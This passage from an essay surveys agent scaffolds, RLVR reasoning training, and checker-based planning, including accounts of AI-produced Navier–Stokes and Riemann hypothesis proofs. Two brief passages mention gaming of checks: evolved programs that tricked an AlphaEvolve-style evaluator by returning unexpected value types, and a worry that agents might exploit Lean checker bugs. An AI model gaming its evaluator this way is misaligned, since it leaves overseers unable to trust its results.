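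All of these comparisons are between scaffolds that already run the loop. A model without a scaffold can't open a file or run a test, so its score on most of these tasks would be zero. The small differences show that working scaffolds are interchangeable for many purposes, but they don't measure how much the loop itself contributes.

### Luck, broken connections and weak models

Part of the disagreement is noise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. With so few tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Many published comparisons are no larger and use one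 run each.

On a set of about 445 tasks, most differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. Liu and Han found that this was apparently because its replies sometimes hit the length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

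Mundane faults like this cause many of the big gaps. Liu and Han cite an earlier test in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a complete one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared five models in four scaffolds, plus two vendors' own scaffolds, and read through matched runs. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run after repeated identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with the content missing. Another, PI, sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished.

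Such details can reverse a ranking. On difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points with the OpenHands scaffold and lost by 30 with PI. PI sets no time limit on commands, but this did little harm to GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limits on most of them.

Very small models need the most help from a scaffold. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. A model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.27 with the best of three rivals. The model mostly gave up in the rival scaffolds, where 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, though they had at least ninety. Mingbird checks that the requested files exist and pass certain tests before it accepts that a job is finished, and turning off most of these checks lowered the score by 0.15. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, but *Harness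 Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) also found large gaps between scaffolds. It compared five, including Mingbird, on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and the best scored 0.56 to 0.82 higher than the worst. Mini-SWE-agent did badly in that comparison partly because the models could not produce replies in the format it requires.

This might suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve, as Starace predicted. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the average scores of ten models in seven scaffolds. The pattern was much weaker for jobs completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score, but its rate of full completion still varied by 9 points across scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score varied by 22.5 points across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one point. Strong models can evidently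 do without much of what a scaffold offers, but they can still work poorly with a particular one.

### Against a newer model

The table compares the two kinds of change by the gap in points between the best and worst scores. Some of these gaps come from subtracting published scores.

| Comparison | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, software tasks | 1 to 8 | 6 to 13 |
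| Liu and Han, larger set of software tasks | 2 to 9 | 22 to 27 |
| Yao and colleagues, general office and technical work | 5 to 10 for nine models, 39 for one | 11 to 46 |
| Li and colleagues, command-line tasks | 6 to 27 | 43 to 54 |
| Zhang and colleagues, software tasks, similar models | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) made the same comparison on professional work. Scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, and by 4.9 and 7.2 points across scaffolds when the model was fixed. The larger range for models is partly expected, because ranges tend to widen with more items and the scaffold comparisons included only three or five. Still, when models differ much in ability, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold.

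These ranges mix old and new models with large and small ones, so comparing successive models from one company shows progress more clearly. In Codex CLI, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 85% on the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 95% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97%. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the score from 82% to 100% in CORE-Agent and from 90% to 92% in Claude Code, but didn't change it in OpenCode. Each of the 39 tasks is worth 2.6 points, so the smaller changes mean little. But Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent counts against the idea that CORE-Agent had simply become obsolete.

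Improvements to mature scaffolds look modest by comparison. Liu and Han found that Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks when they used a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and also when they removed the file-editing tools. They also cite a study of another scaffold in which 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. On software tasks at least, recent progress seems to have come mostly from the models. The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference to cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold Liu and Han tested cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

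### Reporting the scaffold with the score

The developers of CORE-Bench concluded from Opus 4.5's jump that AI companies should disclose the scaffold behind every result they publish. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this with a standard "Harness Card" that would list the tools, the budget, how the scaffold manages context, when it retries, what it checks, what it logs and what it permits. To compare models, they accept either testing all of them in one specified scaffold or varying both model and scaffold and reporting every combination. *OfficePrism* (2026) uses the second method for office tasks and found a median gap of 8.6 points between five scaffolds.

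Testing a model in its vendor's own scaffold doesn't always show it at its best. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its vendor's scaffold than in a neutral one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing the scaffold users will use if the aim is to learn what they will get, and trying several and taking the best if the aim is to learn the most a model can do. Liu and Han would also rerun the unchanged setup in every comparison. A company can describe its scaffold in full and still have picked the one that makes its model look best, a problem with disclosure that Zhang and colleagues leave open.

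## Does training models to reason answer the charge that they only react?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone recognizes a face. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. In a 2019 lecture, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, argued that deep learning had so far captured only System 1. LeCun gave Fridman a reason to think this of language models. They spend the same computation on each token whether the question is easy or hard, whereas a person can think for longer about a hard question.

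Developers now train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models use more tokens, and therefore more computation, on hard questions. This answers LeCun's complaint as he stated it, but a skeptic can still argue that a long series of reactions is not deliberation.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists have made LeCun's complaint precise. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, does many calculations in parallel within each layer but runs its layers one after another, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. The matching class of circuits is TC0, whose circuits have a fixed depth but can grow wider with the length of the input, at most polynomially. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a proof that TC0 circuits can approximate any transformer of fixed depth extremely closely.

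Suppose a model gets a list of flights and must determine whether a traveler can get from one city to another. The obvious method is to follow the flights from city to city, but a long enough route takes more steps than the network has layers. Most computer scientists believe that no TC0 circuit can solve this problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that at a fixed depth, the network's width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the list's length. If layers can be added instead, their number only has to grow with the logarithm of that length.

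A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. In the flight problem, the model can write down each city it reaches and continue from there. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can simulate circuits of size T. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that such a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, if the number of tokens is unlimited.

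These theorems concern what some choice of weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't show which problems a given model will fail, or whether training will find those weights. But experimental results fit the theorems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning helped only on benchmarks of problems thought to be inherently serial, and not on tasks within TC0. It also cites an earlier test in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school math problems with written steps, and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them.

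### Training on graded attempts

Being able to write down steps doesn't make them good steps. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to write better ones. In the most common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

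advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one gets about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token of the successful attempt more probable and every token of the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It usually caps the size of each change. The updated model then tries new problems, and the cycle repeats many times.

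Nobody has to show the model a worked solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a human demonstrator's skill therefore no longer limits the model, but the model can still improve only at things the reward can detect.

When every attempt in a group fails, all the scores equal the mean, so all the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. This happens often with hard problems. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time.

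Even a useful pass-or-fail grade carries at most 1 bit of information. It averages 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, yet an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. Pretraining gets feedback from every token. If each token carried 2 bits, 10,000 tokens would carry 20,000 bits, about 25,000 times as much as the grade on a problem the model solves a quarter of the time. The practical gap is smaller, because much of that information concerns wording, while the grade is entirely about success. It is still large enough that researchers look for ways to learn more from each attempt, such as self-distillation.

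In January 2025, four months after o1 appeared, DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-R1 and reported an experiment that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Both models are long out of date, but their method has become standard.

### New ability or better reliability?

RLVR can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, so it might teach nothing new and only make the model produce its best existing solutions more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64. If training only improves reliability, the base model should match the trained one given enough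 attempts.

They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

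A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can reach. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts, because it added reasoning patterns from the stronger model.

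Some later work supports them. *What Broke & Why* reports that its own training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the best-of-64 score by about three. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a proof that such losses are unavoidable. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies, with probabilities that add up to 1. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, raising the probability of one strategy must make some problems harder for the model. The proof relies heavily on the set being fixed, which rules out training that creates new strategies. Liu also shows that the loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

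### How solid is the crossover?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. For all four, the base model's curve crossed the trained model's on the chart. But Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model led early and trailed later. Only one of the nine models met that standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests.

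The limit on answer length mattered a great deal. Base models often ramble, and an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. For one trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the charts showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed real crossovers, and two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had argued that unusually long training can enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead of its base model on the first attempt and 2.1 points behind after 128 attempts.

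The loss came from only 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training improved performance on hard problems, so "narrowing" poorly describes what happened to most of them.

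### Building new solutions from old steps

To claim that training created a skill, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore trained a small model from scratch in an invented grammar. The pretraining data contained only single-step rewrites, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In the test problems, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to finish one step at a time.

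On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it regularly solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rewrites, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. Rewarding only the final letter was enough to produce the shortcuts, but they appeared reliably only when the model had seen reductions in sequence during pretraining. Seeing the same number of isolated reductions was not enough.

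A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, used logic circuits. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty with 16 attempts each, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required. These results are less general than they look because the length limit ruled out the method that the starting models knew. Training added a faster way to do things they could already do one by one.

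The two sides disagree partly about what counts as one ability. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, too rarely for sampling to be a practical way to find it. If training raises the success rate to 98% per step, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time, even though training has only made each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in this way. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning combines skills into new ones only if the model already has the component skills.

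RLVR usually can't supply a component that the base model lacks. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely fixed physics errors on problems that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts. But a little outside help can improve results. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the models' ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

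Studies of the networks' internals also find that training mostly amplifies what is already there, with some signs of novelty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the internal features associated with reasoning were present before training, but that 13 emerged during it. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into a small model's reasoning and tested how well its internal activity revealed them. The mistakes were about as detectable at the end of training as at the start, with little change across 13 checkpoints. But first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain.

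The evidence favors a mixed answer. RLVR mainly makes the steps a model can already perform more reliable, but it can also combine them into new procedures. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models that have since proved famous conjectures. The results may therefore understate how much RLVR can build from existing steps.

### Puzzles that get longer

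The best-known attack on reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that didn't reason at length, using four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

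On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and the reasoning models often found the solution and then kept exploring wrong ones. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

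Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results as evidence that even reasoning models can't reliably go beyond what resembles their training data. Apple's results gave this reading some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle.

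Critics found faults in the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing problems had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of the same models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Listing all 32,767 moves would not have fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens, which allows fewer than two tokens per move. But the models were already failing at 8 disks, which takes only 255 moves, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse. The program is also a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

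An accumulation of small slips is a better explanation. A model that gets 99% of moves right will finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time but a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time, which looks like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with shuffled disk labels, to rule out memorized solutions, and found that the decline was consistent with small random errors adding up. This is a partial defense of the models, though deliberate thinking is supposed to include noticing and correcting slips.

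Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors aren't always so random. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes were rare and evenly spread. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, mistakes clustered at a few positions that GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote couldn't correct them. When repeated answers disagreed, their scaffold had the model write out eight moves ahead, which often exposed the mistake. GPT-5.2 then solved Checkers Jumping every time with 16 pieces on each side, and 80% of the time with 17, which takes 323 moves.

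By March 2026, models therefore collapsed well beyond the point Apple had reported, but they had a strategy in the prompt and a scaffold that controlled when to look ahead. They ran at low reasoning effort, so the test doesn't show how far they could have gone without this help.

### How much a model can do without writing

The System 1 charge assumes that a model can't do much before it writes anything. One way to check this is to measure the model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete, in human working time) when it has to answer immediately. The figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* don't measure this, because they are for agents that can reason and use tools.

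*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the time horizon for immediate answers at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The second figure is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the data barely showed where it starts to fail. A simple fit gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that nobody knew Astra would fail every two-hour task, and preferred to say only that its horizon was probably above 8 minutes.

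The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative than the average. Without writing any reasoning, Astra correctly answered 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions. It also solved 55% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's original ARC set, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, and 70% of problems in the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. But it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which use a similar grid with arithmetic. People usually solve these by making a tentative entry, following its consequences and going back if it fails. According to the theory, this sort of serial work should be hard to do in a single pass, though these puzzles are too small for the theorems to settle the matter.

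Meaningless text can help too. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. Because the text is fixed in advance, it can't carry an intermediate result from the last layer back to the first. Some of the benefit of longer text therefore comes from extra computation alone.

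### System 2 in function or in mechanism?

Trained reasoning comes close to functioning like System 2 on problems whose answers a program can check. The models reason longer on harder questions, try several approaches, drop ones that fail, and solve problems that the same networks get wrong when they answer immediately. But the likeness is incomplete, since the models Apple tested stopped reasoning early, a model trained with ProRL repeated a wrong answer to a problem its base model could solve, and current models still fail some questions that people find easy.

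Written reasoning resembles Kahneman's System 2 in one important way. Each step can depend on the step before, as in long multiplication on paper, which gives the network a kind of computation that a single pass lacks. A long chain of reactions can therefore amount to more than reaction. System 2 also monitors System 1 and overrides it when an intuition seems wrong. The evidence that reasoning models do this is weaker. Bangera and Gupta found no improvement in how clearly a small model represented its own mistakes, and GPT-5.2 got past its worst positions with a scaffold that signaled when to look ahead. The comparison can't go much further, because Kahneman described the two systems as fictitious characters, not parts of the brain.

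People learn to check their work from a modest number of exercises, often with a teacher who points to the wrong line. RLVR needs a great many attempts and gets at most one bit of information from each. This supports Sutskever's complaint about how much practice models need more than it supports the claim that they can only react.

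## Can tools, search and automatic checkers supply planning?

Planning means choosing a series of actions in advance, so that each is possible when its turn comes and together they reach the goal. Two skeptics have argued that language models can't do this reliably on their own. LeCun argues that failure becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the result, it will complete 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Kambhampati and colleagues agree that models generate useful candidate plans, but hold that they can't determine which ones will work. An outside checker could help with both problems, as long as the model can go back and try again.

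### Mistakes that a model can undo

LeCun told Fridman that his calculation assumes errors are independent, which he called a very strong assumption. It also assumes that errors are never corrected. If a checker caught 90% of wrong steps and never rejected a right one, and the model replaced every rejected step, about 99.9% of the accepted steps would be right. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly would rise to about 90%, with only about one extra attempt in the whole series.

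The improvement depends on detecting a mistake and undoing it. A programming agent can run a test, see it fail and restore the old version of a file. An agent that has sent a confidential document to the wrong customer may find out at once, but it can't take the document back. Trying again also helps little if the model keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-5.2 often did at a few positions in Checkers Jumping.

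### Propose, test, keep or discard

A checker can also test whole answers. The model generates one, and the scaffold keeps it if it passes or prompts the model for another if it fails. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries.

Those odds are useful only if the checker can identify the right answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 200 tries it will accept about four right answers and two wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in three is wrong. On a harder problem, where the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the same checker would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. To keep wrong answers to 1% of those accepted, it could let through only one wrong answer in 100,000.

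Kambhampati and his group doubt that a model can do this checking itself. They gave GPT-4 graph-coloring problems, which involve coloring each point in a network so that no two linked points have the same color. GPT-4 was as bad at judging colorings as at producing them. When it criticized and revised its own answers, its score fell, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended up with a wrong one.

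In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, external critics check the plans that a language model proposes. "Hard" critics test whether a plan can run and stays within limits such as a budget. "Soft" critics judge matters of style, and a language model can serve as one. The model also translates each plan into the notation that a critic needs. A controller then combines the objections into the next prompt, which can range from "try again" to a list of every fault. A human expert helps write down the rules once for each domain, and a user clarifies the goal once for each problem. People are otherwise not involved, since their hints could lead the model to the answer.

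Any plan that passes the hard critics is correct if their description of the world is accurate. But the critics can only approve plans that the model proposes. Feedback from a plan checker raised the success rate on ordinary block-stacking problems to 82% within 15 rounds. On the disguised version, the rate reached only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

Later systems for mathematics have used models as their own checkers with more success. Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, search them for errors as a strict grader would, and revise them. They accepted only solutions that passed repeated checks, and solved five of the six problems this way. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system from 2026, uses a similar cycle for research problems, but experts found that most of the solutions its checker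 accepted for open problems posed by Paul Erdős were wrong. Contrary to Kambhampati's strongest claim, models can evidently do some useful checking, but these checks don't give the guarantee he asks for.

### Evolving a program

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, applies the loop to computer programs. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the model's weights don't change during the search.

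In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One kind of problem is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A traditional search adds or removes one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead looks for better search programs, and gives each one perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best network found so far. A single slow call to the model can therefore lead to millions of quick tests.

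AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. Setting up a problem usually took people a few hours at most. A cheap model beat the published record on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars, but on a harder problem the same model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. The same loop with the same evaluator therefore achieved more with a better model.

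The evaluator also has to be good. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes programs that tricked the evaluator into giving them higher scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled with problems that had no smooth score to optimize. Open-source successors, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025), keep the same basic loop. Experts still have to write a lot before the loop can start. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns software that computes on encrypted data, they supply the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator.

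### A checker that almost never errs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks proofs written in Lean and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Because the kernel almost never accepts a bad proof, a model can make a very large number of attempts without false successes hiding a correct one. The system can also check a long proof one lemma at a time, which keeps errors from compounding.

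However, the kernel is itself software. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability.

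Formalizing a major theorem in Lean used to take specialists years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude formalized that theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, working from a one-line goal. But mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem for decades, so Claude did not have to discover that it could be proved.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes their solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, and the outside force acting on it stays smooth throughout.

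An unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the argument. In the successful group, the scaffold ran about 10,000 copies of the model at once and let them exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

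OpenAI's staff made several strategic decisions. They started the project after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove the versions of the problem in which the flow always stays smooth, and other groups to prove the versions in which it can break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

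It is hard to know how much the large scaffold contributed. In Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, describes a team of agents as a way to do more thinking at once. He says a team is less efficient than one agent holding all the context, but much faster. He also admits that there is little good science on groups this large.

Earlier mathematicians had also worked out much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had learned to build a breakdown by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the force in their version was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. The agents overcame that last obstacle, which is a remarkable result.

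Lean certified the theorem, but not the paper that OpenAI published with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that their arguments differ. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and uses a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the mistake corrected. A checker like Lean can therefore confirm a conclusion without confirming the reasoning that people read.

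### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros of a certain kind lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to TechSpot, Claude used 60 agents and tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the people involved mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going."

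*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account by Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, of the work behind the complete proof he released on November 20. The work ran from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude also suggested how many times to repeat a key construction, a number that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

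An expert's direction may explain why this attempt succeeded and the one in August did not. But the attempts are not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI's result came out in between and Claude may have improved. The published accounts also give few details about the scaffold.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both a 17-million-line Lean proof and the statement it proves. Dozens of people compiled the proof within a day, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted it. The statement is part of Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, and number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly.

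People still have much to learn about how the proof works. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports successfully checking both the original and a 76,000-line version that some of Alpöge's colleagues produced with Claude. His 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves thirteen steps to be proved in ordinary mathematical language. Until mathematicians fill in such gaps, they will find it hard to judge how much of the proof follows familiar strategies and how much is a new plan.

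### Tasks that nobody can replay

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Even where success is easy to check, models may improve slowly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the example of computer use, where he thinks progress has been much slower than in programming, even though anyone can check whether an agent bought the right item or submitted a tax return.

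His explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. RLVR needs many attempts to teach a model anything, so developers must be able to run them in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way. To train a programming model, they can make a thousand copies of a software project and have an agent try to add the same missing feature to each one. They can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them.

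Developers can get around the problem by building imitations of popular websites and programs. Patel says this currently takes a lot of labor, but he expects coding models to do it eventually, and computer use to improve quickly once they can. He adds that models see less high-quality visual data in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. These limits could also slow progress, so slow progress alone doesn't show that grindability is the main obstacle. Rapid improvement once realistic imitations became available would be better evidence.

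Running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected would be much harder to simulate. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which decision won it. Similar limits apply after training. A model can test a thousand versions of a program and keep the best, but it can't make a thousand opening offers to the same supplier. Patel considers it an open question whether practice on repeatable tasks will carry over to tasks like these.

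### Where the planning happens

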